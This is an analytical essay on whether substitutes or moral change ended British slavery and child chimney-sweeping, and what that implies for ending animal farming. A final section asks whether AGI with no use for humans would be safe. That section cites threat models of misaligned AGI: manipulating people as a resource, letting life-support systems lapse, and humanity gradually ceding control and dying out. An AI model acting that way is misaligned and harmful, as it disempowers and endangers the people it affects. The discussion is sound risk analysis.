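If the second and third steps are right, British slavery was nearly obsolete when Parliament ended it, and abolition cost the country little. The first step could be true even if Williams was wrong about abolition.

### Was slavery still profitable?

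In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) disputed the second step. He argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

Trade figures support Drescher. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Trinidad and what became British Guiana were also very profitable for the first three decades of the 19th century, which is hard to reconcile with exhausted soil and a declining industry.

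Slave prices also reflected the work that buyers expected slaves to do in future. Officials used sales from 1822 to 1830 to value the slaves in the colonies at about £45 million, or roughly £56 each. Planters who expected slavery to become unprofitable would not have bought people at such prices.

The third step has a timing problem, because free trade did not become a major force in British politics until after Parliament had voted for emancipation. Free trade also conflicted with the anti-slavery cause, because the cheapest sugar came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that duties protecting sugar from the British colonies cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. When Parliament equalised the duties in 1846, it made slave-grown sugar easier to sell in Britain.

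Sugar was still a fairly small part of Britain's economy. Daunton (2023) estimates that West Indian sugar added £5.4 million in value in 1805, compared with £14.7 million for iron and £12.8 million for woollen textiles. Sugar could therefore be very profitable for planters without being indispensable to Britain. Growth in other industries may have made abolition easier to afford. This claim is weaker than Williams's but more plausible.

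### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade and slavery cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
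| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The items actually add up to 1.95%. The stated total is correct only without the exports to West Africa, perhaps because those overlap with the goods for slave traders. More importantly, the government paid out only about 0.14% of national income, on compensation and enforcement. Most of the rest is income that Britons would have earned if they had kept trading in slaves and using their labour, so its size depends on how the slave economy would have grown.

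Dello-Iacovo reports Drescher's estimate that the end of slavery and the fall in sugar production caused a loss of 5% of GDP. This is a different measure from Kaufmann and Pape's 60-year average, and neither figure is precise, but both are large. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in the late 20th century, gave about 1% of its national income.

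The effect of the naval patrols is less clear. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) says they captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil banned imports in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eliminating about 80% of the trade, largely because they attribute Brazil's ban to British coercion.

The 1833 settlement included £20 million for the slave owners, about 5.6% of Britain's annual national income. Officials projected that paying it off would require an across-the-board tax rise of 4% for ten years. The freed people received no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Owners received less than half of the official value of their slaves in cash, plus several years of this labour. Emancipation therefore did require a sacrifice, but taxpayers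 bore much of the loss that would otherwise have fallen on owners.

### Why Britain accepted the cost

Kaufmann and Pape find that most Britons considered slavery immoral by the mid-18th century, but that there was no significant constituency for ending it until the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown also stresses this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

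Then the campaign grew quickly. Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792 and more than 5,000 against slavery in 1833. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers signed a petition in 1789 saying they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade to end anyway. Fewer people gave up slave-grown sugar. Faunalytics' *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* reports that the boycott peaked at around 4% to 6% of the population. A person could sign a petition without giving up anything until the law passed, and then everyone else would have to make sacrifices too.

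The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Their three largest groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, but elections were close and Dissenters were well organised. Kaufmann and Pape think British governments would almost certainly not have accepted the costs without this political leverage. They also argue that most abolitionists were motivated more by a wish to reform England than by a duty to Africans. These abolitionists saw slavery as one of several national sins that God would punish.

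That complicates the moral explanation. People gave up a use that still benefited them because their beliefs changed, but those beliefs were partly about what they owed to God and their own country. A committed minority was enough to bring about abolition as long as the majority tolerated it, even if most people did not care enough to stop buying sugar.

### Where historians stand

Most specialists now reject Williams's claim that economic decline caused abolition, especially for 1807. The New York Review of Books lists David Eltis, David Richardson, Barry Higman, John McCusker and J. R. Ward among those who agree with Drescher about decline. A review of the evidence in the same magazine criticises Drescher for not separating the colonies' profitability from their social and structural problems, and suggests that older islands such as Barbados may have influenced public opinion more than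 the rich new colonies did. A minority still disagrees with Drescher, including David Ryden, who has argued that a glut of sugar before 1807 helped the abolitionists.

Williams's first step has held up better, though not in its strongest form. Eltis and Stanley Engerman argued in 2000 that Britain could have industrialised without slavery. More recent historians of American capitalism have revived the idea that slavery was central to industrial growth, and the dispute continues. Either way, past profits do not show that slavery had stopped being profitable.

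*Eric Williams*, a survey of reviews of Williams's book, concludes that after its publication nobody could write about abolition as an isolated moral act. Gardner (2022) finds the same in three newer books, which present abolition as the uncertain result of resistance by enslaved people and material forces, not of superior British morality. *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* describes how the planters' lobby reached into the royal family, the Church of England and the banks, so the abolitionists needed a change in who held power as well as in what people believed.

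The 1807 ban on the slave trade may also have made emancipation easier. Planters in Cuba and Brazil could still import slaves while British planters could not, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Some of that fall came after emancipation. But to the extent that British slavery was in economic decline by 1833, the ban, which was a moral decision, was partly responsible.

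### Cotton in the United States

The United States is a clearer case against obsolescence, because its planters still needed people to pick cotton long after Congress and the states abolished slavery in 1865. Successful mechanical pickers did not sell in large numbers until the 1940s, and machines did not pick most of the crop until about 1960. Dello-Iacovo cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who similarly argues that southern farming in general mechanised too late for mechanisation to have been the immediate cause of abolition.

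The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made American slavery more profitable. It separated cotton fibres from seeds so quickly that planters could sell much more cotton, but people still had to pick it. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Railways similarly increased the demand for horses.

American slaveholders gave up slavery because they lost a war they had fought to keep it, not because conscience persuaded them. Employers could no longer own people, but they still wanted cheap labour and found other ways to get it. Many freed people picked cotton as sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for part of the crop and often stayed in debt.

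### Britain's climbing boys

Britain had a good substitute for child chimney sweeps for about 70 years before it stopped exploiting them. A typical flue measured 9 by 14 inches, so master sweeps sent small children up to clean it. In 1864 the reformer Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that they usually started between the ages of six and eight. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he read out testimony from a Nottingham sweep who described hardening children's elbows and knees by rubbing them with brine beside a hot fire. Some boys suffocated or burned, and others later developed cancer from the soot.

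Early reformers asked for better treatment of climbing boys but did not try to end the practice, according to *The Climbing Boy Campaigns in Britain, c. 1770-1840* (van Manen, 2010). In 1796 the Society of Arts offered a prize for a device to clean chimneys, and in 1803 campaigners founded the Society for Superseding the Necessity of Climbing Boys. George Smart won an award in 1805 for a brush on hollow rods that a sweep could push up from the fireplace. The Society of Arts, now the RSA, describes it as cheap and effective in all but the most crooked flues. But users in Sheffield found it awkward and unreliable, and in 1828 the campaigners adopted a better machine by Joseph Glass.

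Glass's machine cleaned chimneys better than a child. In *The Twenty-First Report of the Society for Superseding Climbing Boys* (1837), a Bank of England official describes a test on 11 chimneys. Boys swept five first, and the machine then removed another 41.5 quarts of soot, or 8.3 per chimney. The machine swept the other six first, and the boys then removed only 19 quarts more, or 3.2 per chimney. A 40-foot machine cost as little as £2 5s, though some crooked flues also needed a small access door, which cost less than 15 shillings on average.

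Master sweeps still had reasons to use boys. The society had given machines away, assuming that sweeps would want them, but many used them badly on purpose. It thought they had noticed two disadvantages: cleaner chimneys needed sweeping less often, and a machine required a man, whose wages would reduce the master's profit. Van Manen's evidence from 25 places in 1828–29 shows how difficult it was to introduce the brush:

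- in nine places campaigners worked successfully with established sweeps;
- in seven they took the machines away from sweeps who had misused them;
- in five they set up outsiders in business;
- in four local pressure made them return the machines to the regular sweeps.

By 1864 Shaftesbury placed more of the blame on customers. He said most master sweeps wanted to stop using boys, but wealthy householders refused to let a machine into the house or to pay for a soot door. One sweep who refused to use boys had lost work at the houses of magistrates and of ladies who claimed to pity the boys. A sweep who switched to the machine could therefore lose business to a less scrupulous competitor.

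Parliament's early laws did little to protect climbing boys. The 1788 Act set a minimum age of eight, the 1834 Act raised it to ten, and the 1840 Act banned anyone under 21 from climbing chimneys. But magistrates often demanded evidence that was almost impossible to obtain. Shaftesbury cited a count of 23 boys who had suffocated in chimneys since 1840.

The brush and the 1840 Act were available throughout England, but results varied widely from place to place. Hansard records Shaftesbury saying in 1853 that London no longer had climbing boys, but a year later he said 4,000 children were still in the trade. Edinburgh had ended the practice decades earlier through local by-laws. Opponents of a stricter law argued that the 1840 Act might have failed because of practical difficulties Parliament could not remove. London's experience makes this unlikely as a general explanation. Sweeps there cleaned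 more than two million chimneys, almost all by machine, and the share of fires that started in flues fell from 11.8% in 1833–42 to 8.6% in the next 20 years.

Another Act in 1864 also failed. In 1875 a climbing boy, George Brewster, died in a flue in Cambridge, and the inquest jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against his master. London Museum's *Chimney sweeps’ soot-stained past* identifies Brewster as the last climbing boy to die from the work. UK Parliament's *Chimney Sweepers Act 1875* then required master sweeps who employed others to get a certificate from the police every year. A court could take the certificate away if a sweep broke the earlier laws, and the police, rather than private citizens, became responsible for enforcing those laws.

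### Substitutes, conscience and law

The case of the climbing boys suggests that moral change and obsolescence both played a part. A substitute reduces what people must give up to act on their conscience, and an enforceable law then stops those who still refuse to switch. Without the brush, a ban would have required householders to rebuild their flues or risk more fires, and Parliament would probably have been much slower to pass one. The brush was very helpful, and perhaps necessary, but it alone did not protect a child whose master or customers preferred the old method.

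Moral concern also led to new technology. Reformers who wanted to protect the boys paid for inventions, tested them in public and trained people to use them. *Chim-Chim-Cher-ee*, from Capitalism's Cradle, describes Smart's device as an invention designed to cause unemployment. Master sweeps had little to gain from a substitute, so campaigners might have waited a long time for them to develop one.

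British slavery fits this position less well. Parliament banned the slave trade while it was profitable, with no machine to replace the slaves and no compensation for the traders. The £20 million in compensation granted to planters in 1833 reduced the losses of the people most able to block abolition, as a cheap substitute might have, but it did not make emancipation cheaper for Britain. A substitute is therefore not always necessary, unless paid labour counts as one.

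It was uncertain whether paid labour was a good substitute for slavery. Adam Smith had argued that free workers cost less than slaves, and abolitionists often predicted that emancipation would be cheap. They were too optimistic about sugar, which cost more to produce with free workers. In other industries the pessimists were wrong. Shaftesbury recalled that opponents of his factory reforms had predicted ruin for employers, parents and children, but one manufacturer who had fought the law later urged him to keep all of it. This anecdote comes from the law's chief advocate, but it shows why the losses people fear before a ban are a poor measure of what they will lose.

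### Why animals may be a harder case

Enslaved people helped free themselves. In 1791 they began the revolution that ended slavery in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Bunk notes that Williams treated the revolution as a cause of abolition more widely. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince British politicians that slavery was becoming dangerous to maintain. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them formerly enslaved, fought for the Union in the American Civil War. Such resistance directly raised the cost of slavery. Animals can injure their handlers or escape, but they cannot plan a revolt across hundreds of farms or bargain over its outcome.

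Enslaved people could also describe their own treatment. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography sold widely in Britain from 1789, and former slaves such as Frederick Douglass spoke to large audiences. Farmed animals depend on people to investigate their conditions and argue on their behalf. Dello-Iacovo lists animals' inability to advocate for themselves as an important difference from earlier human rights movements.

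The climbing boys are a closer comparison to farmed animals, because most were too young to organise or go to court. But some gave evidence as adults about how they had been treated, which farmed animals can never do. One master sweep told the government's investigators that he opposed the use of boys because he remembered his own suffering, and showed them a scar from a beating he had received at the age of six.

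Abolitionists could also appeal to a belief that many of their opponents shared. Kaufmann and Pape argue that once Britons recognised Africans as fellow human beings, they could not completely deny Africans' dignity. People have no equally settled belief about what they owe to a pig or a shrimp, so animal advocates first have to persuade them of one.

Finally, Britain could end slavery without ending plantation work, because planters could offer wages to the people they had enslaved. Some freed people refused or demanded better terms, which is one reason sugar became more expensive, but planters could still produce it. Livestock farmers have no similar option, because an animal has to be killed for its meat. People who want to stop killing animals for food therefore have to persuade others to eat something else, and for most consumers the quality and price of that substitute will matter more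 than the price of sugar grown by free workers did.

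## Does it matter whether a substitute or a change of mind ends animal use?

If a cheap substitute ends meat production, farmers will stop breeding chickens for slaughter even if attitudes toward chickens don't change. Some animal advocates would be content with that. Others fear that people who gave up meat only because they preferred a substitute would keep using animals wherever no substitute existed, and might go back to meat if its price fell.

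The disagreement is partly about psychology. People may use animals because they think little of them, but using animals may also lower people's opinion of them. If it does, a good substitute could remove one obstacle to moral change and leave campaigners with less persuading to do.

### Do people think less of animals because they eat them?

Many people enjoy meat but dislike the idea of hurting animals, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to live with it is to believe that cows and pigs have simple minds and cannot suffer much. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Steve Loughnan and colleagues had people eat either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and assigned a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly made them less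 likely to think the cow had the mental states needed to suffer.

Merely thinking of an animal as food may be enough to reduce people's moral concern for it. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country. They varied whether the text presented the animal as food, whether anyone killed it, and whether people were responsible for its death. Only the food label made readers think the animal less able to suffer, which reduced their moral concern. Because the animal lived so far away, few readers can have been justifying eating it themselves. A substitute might therefore do little to change how people regard chickens if they still thought of chickens as food.

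Brock Bastian and colleagues ran three more studies for *Don't mind meat?* (2012). In one, students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on mental capacities such as fear and memory, and said whether they would eat them. In another, students saw a picture of a cow or a lamb and read in the caption that it would move to another paddock to graze. They then saw the other animal and read that it would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated both studies with far more people in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024).

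| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 and 66 Australian students | 959 American adults |
| Correlation, across animals, between perceived mind and willingness to eat | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Correlation, across animals, between perceived mind and how wrong it seems to eat them | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Standardised effect of learning that an animal will go to slaughter | 0.40 | 0.30 |

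The replication succeeded, but the effect of the caption was small. The animal's average rating fell from 4.81 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale when participants learned that it would go to slaughter. Participants rated the grazing animal first, so some of this fall may come from answering the same questions twice.

The correlations in the table compare animals with one another. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead, those who credited animals with more of a mind were barely less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). All the participants ate meat, so this comparison leaves out the people who differ most. The team did not repeat Bastian's third study, which tested the supposed motive most directly. In that study, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards played down animals' minds and then felt less bad.

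These experiments measured changes over minutes, so they don't show whether people who give up meat think better of animals years later. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* that vegetarians and vegans credit most kinds of animals with greater mental capacities than meat eaters do. But many of them presumably stopped eating meat because they already thought this way, so the comparison cannot show how much their diet changed their views.

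### How do people react to news of a substitute?

Two large American experiments found that news of a good meat substitute made people less critical of farming. If people play down animals' suffering in order to keep eating meat, the news should have made them more critical.

Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, analysed 1,502 responses from adults who had each read one of four short articles, assigned at random. The articles covered cultivated meat, plant-based meat that closely imitates real meat, plant-based food that does not imitate meat, and the use of phone data to prevent traffic jams. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they would support bans on slaughterhouses or factory farms and whether they would join a demonstration. On a five-point scale of opposition to animal farming, those who had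 read about either cultivated meat or the realistic plant-based meat scored 0.17 points lower than the others. The article about ordinary plant-based food had no such effect.

Dello-Iacovo offers several possible explanations. Readers may have decided that animal farming would end whether or not they acted. They may have found the substitutes unnatural or unappetising, which made ordinary meat look better. Or the articles may have reminded them that animals are food. Harris found no significant change in how much of a mind readers attributed to animals, or in their speciesism, the belief that some beings matter less because of their species. Readers seem to have become less willing to support action against farming without thinking any worse of the animals.

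Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, began with a mathematical model of the meat paradox. A person who eats meat pays a moral cost of

ω × x × c

where c is the amount of meat, x is how harmful the person believes farming to be, and ω is how strongly that person feels guilt. Someone who expects to eat a lot of meat gains more by believing that x is small. In the model, halving the amount of meat halves the gain from playing down a little of the harm. A substitute that people intend to eat should therefore make them readier to admit that farming hurts animals.

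The team tested this on 6,000 American adults. Participants read about a conventional, plant-based or cultivated meatball, and almost all of them then watched a 90-second undercover video from a pig farm. On a five-point scale, those who had read about the cultivated meatball agreed 0.24 points less than those who had read about the conventional one that vegetarian food is morally preferable to factory-farmed meat. The plant-based meatball had no significant effect. Neither substitute significantly changed how much of a possible $20 bonus people would give to an animal charity, which matters because donating costs them money, unlike agreeing with a statement.

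Much depended on whether people liked the idea of cultivated meat. Nearly 40% said they were "not interested at all", although a majority said they would eat it. The researchers showed half of the cultivated-meat group comments that called it disgusting and unnatural. Those who read the comments became less interested in the product and came to believe that ordinary farming harms animals less. This fits the model, since an unwanted substitute won't reduce how much meat someone expects to eat. Freitas-Groff and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which French students made fewer arguments in favour of meat after hearing about a substitute for foie gras. Foie gras already troubles many people, so they may be more willing to give up foie gras than meatballs.

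The overall effect still counts against the expectation that cultivated meat will improve attitudes towards animals. Believing that cultivated meat is coming seems, if anything, to make people slightly more comfortable with meat from animals. But all these participants read about a food they could not buy. To test whether substitutes improve people's opinion of animals, researchers would have to follow people who had eaten one for years and compare them with similar people who had not.

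### Polls and ballots

Polls can make moral change look much closer than it is. In a 2017 survey by Sentience Institute and the polling company Ipsos, nearly half of Americans backed bans on factory farms and slaughterhouses. The survey also found 33% support for a ban on all animal farming, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. It asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I support a ban on the factory farming of animals". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, but the survey's designers mostly avoided reversed statements because they worried about confusing people. They admitted that this might have been a mistake.

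The lower figure of about 8% comes from Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a survey of 700 people that included arguments for and against closing slaughterhouses. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.3% to 14%, far below the 39% to 43% in earlier surveys.

Real votes have fallen between these extremes. In September 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years. In November 2024 nearly two-thirds of Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, which would have closed a lamb plant with about 160 workers. In Sonoma County, California, about 85% voted against a ban on large livestock farms. Denver's result is close to the earlier polls on slaughterhouses, but the city is much more liberal than the country, and Harris found that conservatives are less opposed to animal farming.

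Voters have been far more willing to improve farm animals' conditions. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed Proposition 12, which requires more space for hens, pigs and calves, even though opponents warned that it would make food more expensive. This is a modest example of moral change, since people accepted possibly higher prices for the sake of animals but did not have to give up eggs or bacon.

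On the day Denver and Sonoma County voted no, Berkeley, California, which had no factory farms, approved a ban on them. The vote suggests that people will readily outlaw a use of animals when they have nothing to lose by it, which gives hope to campaigners who want substitutes to come first. Some other campaigners object to such a ban because it requires no sacrifice.

### The argument that the route matters

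Dello-Iacovo approached the question as a longtermist, someone who thinks the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter a great deal. In this analysis, the end of animal use counts as mainly social if halving the social efforts behind it, such as campaigns, would be more likely to prevent it than halving the technological efforts. Dello-Iacovo came to lean slightly further towards the view that a social ending would be better in the long run. This applies mainly to an ending driven by concern for animals themselves. Persuading people to avoid meat for their own health might be no better in the long run than selling them a substitute.

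Fai, a contributor to an online forum, had made a bolder case that September in *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming*. A lock-in is a change that later generations cannot easily undo. Fai argued that people can abolish factory farming for moral reasons only while it still exists, so if substitutes replace it first, humanity will lose its only chance to do so. In Fai's view, a later ban would require no sacrifice and might lead people to overestimate their moral progress.

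Fai also worried about the precedent that ending animal farming through substitutes would set. Companies promise that their substitutes will be tastier, safer, healthier, greener and cheaper than meat. If people stop farming animals only when all of that is true, campaigners for the next group of victims will have little reason to expect anyone to accept a loss. Fai wrote the post in five hours, did no new research, and invited readers to find the flaws.

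Others had raised similar concerns. The philosopher Ben Bramble warned in *Lab-grown meat could let humanity ignore a serious moral failing* (2017) that the technology posed a moral problem despite its benefits. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat less meat, asked in Fast Company whether the world would still need animal advocacy once it had lab-grown meat. The argument rests mainly on three claims: that animal uses can return, that other uses will continue, and that people will learn to wait for technology.

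### Can a use come back?

A use that ends because of prices can return when prices change. Dello-Iacovo suggests that substitutes may not remain more efficient than animals, and that survivors of a global catastrophe might turn to animals for food. Animal uses have returned before. Whaling revived to supply oil for margarine, and when Cuba lost its supply of Soviet fuel in the early 1990s, many of its farmers went back to ploughing with oxen.

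Moral and legal endings can also fail. Despite the 1986 suspension of commercial whaling, Japan continued to catch hundreds of whales a year in the name of research. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial hunting. Dello-Iacovo acknowledges that people rarely forget how to make something useful, so a technology may even be a safer guarantee than a law, which a new parliament can repeal.

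The best evidence that moral reasons last longer comes from individual diets. In a survey that Dello-Iacovo cites, 68% of current vegetarians and vegans gave animal protection as a motive, but only 27% of former ones did. Health was a common motive in both groups, at 69% and 58%. People who care about animals may be more likely to stick to the diet. But current vegetarians also gave more reasons of every kind, and some may have started for their health and begun to care about animals later, which would make the moral reason partly a result of staying vegetarian.

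It is therefore reasonable to worry that a use could return, but the evidence does not clearly favour either substitution or a change of mind. Much would depend on how strongly people wanted to resume the use. Someone with a moral objection to meat might still refuse it if its price fell slightly, but perhaps not during a famine.

### What happens to the other uses?

The claim that other uses will continue is much better supported. People still ride and race horses, long after cars replaced them on the roads, and cultured meat would do nothing for laboratory mice. The sociologist Corey Wrenn objects in *In Vitro Meat* that cultured meat overlooks animals raised for food but not directly for their flesh, such as laying hens, and all animals outside the food industry.

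Fai adds fur and other fashion materials, pets, pigments and waste treatment, and imagines industries that do not exist yet. Suppose cultivated meat ended farming for food in 2030, while a new industry was raising a billion insects a year to make semiconductors. Campaigners might think they had nearly won and stop campaigning. If the insect industry then grew, it could use more animals than the farms ever had. The numbers are invented, but insect farming is already expanding and relatively few people campaign against it.

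Moral change can also stop at one use or one species. Britain banned bull-baiting but still allowed cattle to be killed for beef, and the American proposal to protect dogs and cats in laboratories leaves out monkeys. Substitutes can leave other uses of animals in place, but this favors a change of mind only if concern for one kind of animal spreads to the rest.

There is some reason to think it does. In a study by Hankins and colleagues, vegetarians and vegans attributed more of a mind to most kinds of animals than meat eaters did, not just to those that people usually eat. But like meat eaters, they rated some kinds lower than others, including animals distantly related to humans. A change of mind about pigs might therefore help dogs and rats a good deal but insects hardly at all.

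### Do people learn to wait for technology?

Dello-Iacovo worries that each moral problem solved by an invention will make people less willing to act on the next one without an invention. Cultivated meat could set an especially strict standard if people wait until it is better than conventional meat in every way. Fai already sees this attitude among vegans who agree that wild animals suffer but want to wait for better technology before trying to help.

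There is very little direct evidence that people become complacent about animal use when they expect technology to end it. Harris's experiment fits this idea if its readers relaxed for that reason, but it fits other explanations just as well. In a similar experiment by Mathur and colleagues (2022) with 1,520 people, reading about welfare reforms such as cage-free eggs had no significant effect on opposition to animal farming, so hearing about progress does not always make people complacent. Parliament also banned the slave trade without waiting for a machine that could cut sugar cane.

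One of Fai's readers pointed out that the opposite effects are just as easy to imagine. Future campaigners might learn from a technological success to choose practical methods, while a long wait for moral progress might make people neglect the prices that keep a cruel practice going. Fai replied that campaigners do discuss which kinds of success keep them motivated, and the two eventually agreed that these particular speculations roughly cancel out. That seems right. The fear that people will learn to wait is plausible but still conjecture.

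### The cost of holding out for moral change

The claim that humanity has only one chance is true in a narrow sense, because nobody can end a practice for moral reasons once it has ended for other reasons. But attitudes towards animals can still change afterwards, and those attitudes probably matter more for the distant future than the date or motive of a ban. Congress, for example, protected wild horses only after tractors had replaced most farm horses. Freitas-Groff and colleagues note that Western attitudes to child labour and urban smog also changed as factories mechanised and furnaces burned more cleanly. These examples show that moral concern can grow alongside a substitute or after it, but they don't show that the substitute caused it.

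Another reader, Tejas, thought persuasion would become easier once substitutes had replaced most meat, because people who rarely eat meat have less reason to reject arguments against it than people who eat it every day. A social psychologist in the same discussion added that people often infer their motives from their behaviour. Someone who has cut down on meat to save money may later believe that concern for animals was part of the reason, and then cut down further. The experiments on the meat paradox make this plausible, although they were too short to test it.

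The most serious objection is that the delay would harm animals. At the 2024 rate of slaughter, putting off the end of animal farming by five years would kill about 440 billion more land animals, not counting fish. Tejas compared this with refusing to hire more police because fear of arrest does not teach criminals that crime is wrong. Such a policy would use today's victims as a means of improving other people's characters, with uncertain results. Tejas thought this could be a grave injustice even if the long-term argument had some merit.

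Fai had argued that the long term could outweigh even losses on this scale. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for billions of years, a small lasting improvement in its values might affect far more beings than are alive now. But we can't tell from the size of the future which route would improve it. If a technological ending is as likely to have good effects on later generations as bad ones, multiplying those effects by billions of years gives no reason to delay it, while the deaths during a delay would be certain.

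Moral change alone also seems unlikely to end animal farming. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has barely changed since 1999, according to polls Dello-Iacovo cites. In 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of a ban on British slaughterhouses by 2050 at 10%. Fai could not answer this objection and called it the best argument against the post's main claim.

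Dello-Iacovo suggests that if powerful AI systems take on the values people hold when they build them, greater concern for animals beforehand could have lasting benefits, which favours moral change. But if such systems arrive while people still farm animals, they could make the farming more efficient and help it continue, which is a reason to end it quickly by any available route. Neither possibility has been tested, and the choice between substitution and moral change depends on how long each would take.

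After reading the comments, Fai changed position. In the updated post, Fai supports developing alternative proteins faster, then starting a large moral and legal campaign once they have replaced about 70% to 80% of factory farming. By then most people would have little to lose from a ban, but it would still require some sacrifice. Many animals would also still be at stake, since a fifth of today's slaughter is more than 17 billion land animals a year.

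The last fifth could be the hardest to end. The remaining customers might be those who most wanted meat from a real animal, and some would probably pay extra for it. One commenter doubted that police could enforce a ban if cultivated and slaughtered meat were chemically identical, since people might keep small slaughterhouses in their backyards. Another replied that companies have little reason to make them identical, and that inspectors could look for the animals instead of testing the meat. Backyard slaughter would be difficult to stop completely, but people could hardly hide sheds of 20,000 chickens from inspectors.

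## Would humans be safer if AGI had no use for them?

Exploiting a person makes sense only if that person is useful. A human worker needs food, sleep and years of training, and may refuse to work. An AGI that could build machines to do the same work better would gain nothing by enslaving people, just as a farmer with a good tractor gains nothing by overworking a horse. On this view, becoming obsolete would protect humans from much of what people have done to animals and to one another.

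*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a related reason for optimism. It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. This is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable about sparrows that plan to raise an owl as their servant, which presumably ends badly for them. But the argument is about conflicts in which both sides are powerful. Humans might not be powerful once machines had taken over their work, and a much stronger agent can do a lot of damage through indifference.

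The argument that humans would be safer if AGI had no use for them is sound for forced labour, but it works only if every other use of people ends too. Range horses lost their buyers after the First World War, and meatpackers then began slaughtering them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that even if nobody needed human labour, AI systems might still manipulate people as a resource in contests between ideologies.

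### Dangers that remain without exploitation

People could lose the systems that keep them alive. Most people don't grow their own food or clean their own water. Farms, power stations and waterworks supply them mainly because they can pay, and most can pay because they work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how an economy run mostly by and for AI systems might stop maintaining these services. Goods that need a lot of material or energy would become more expensive, and some necessities might eventually disappear from the market. Entertainment could remain cheap and plentiful, because producing it would mostly require computation.

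Humans and machines could also compete for land and energy. Suppose an acre grows food worth $1,000 a year, and a computing company would pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A landowner who wants the most money will choose the panels. If enough landowners do the same, food becomes expensive even though nobody intends to starve anyone.

Finally, an AI-run economy could harm people as a side effect, much as fishing crews kill fish they never meant to catch. Industry without human workers or customers would have less reason to keep the air breathable. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as the causes. His estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it, and few forecasts are so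 gloomy, but the mechanism is plausible even if the probability is much lower.

None of these dangers requires hostility. A system that exploits people has some reason to keep them alive, but an indifferent system that doesn't need them would lose nothing if they died.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would become less important to production, as horses had in farming until tractors replaced them. Writers on AGI have often repeated the comparison. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Human entertainers, athletes and companions might likewise keep their jobs, but there might not be enough such jobs for everyone.

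In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith replies to the fear that humans will become "obsolete like horses". Machines have long been replacing human tasks, but new tasks seem to have appeared faster than old ones vanished. In 1950, for example, nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist.

That is good evidence about past machines, which took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do both, and an AGI could also learn any new job as soon as the job appeared. Demand for horses also grew for decades before it collapsed.

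A reader's comment on *Learning more from horse employment history* treats the question as a race between technology that makes people more productive and technology that replaces them. In the reader's simple model, people can stay employed at decent wages indefinitely if the first kind improves fast enough. If it improves by 1% to 2% a year and the second by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. At 2% and 10%, the ratio of replacement technology to the other kind would grow almost tenfold in 30 years. Technology could not keep horses employed in this way, because a horse cannot learn to drive a tractor.

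### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each specialises in the work for which it gives up least. Suppose a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals:

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
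|---|---|---|---|
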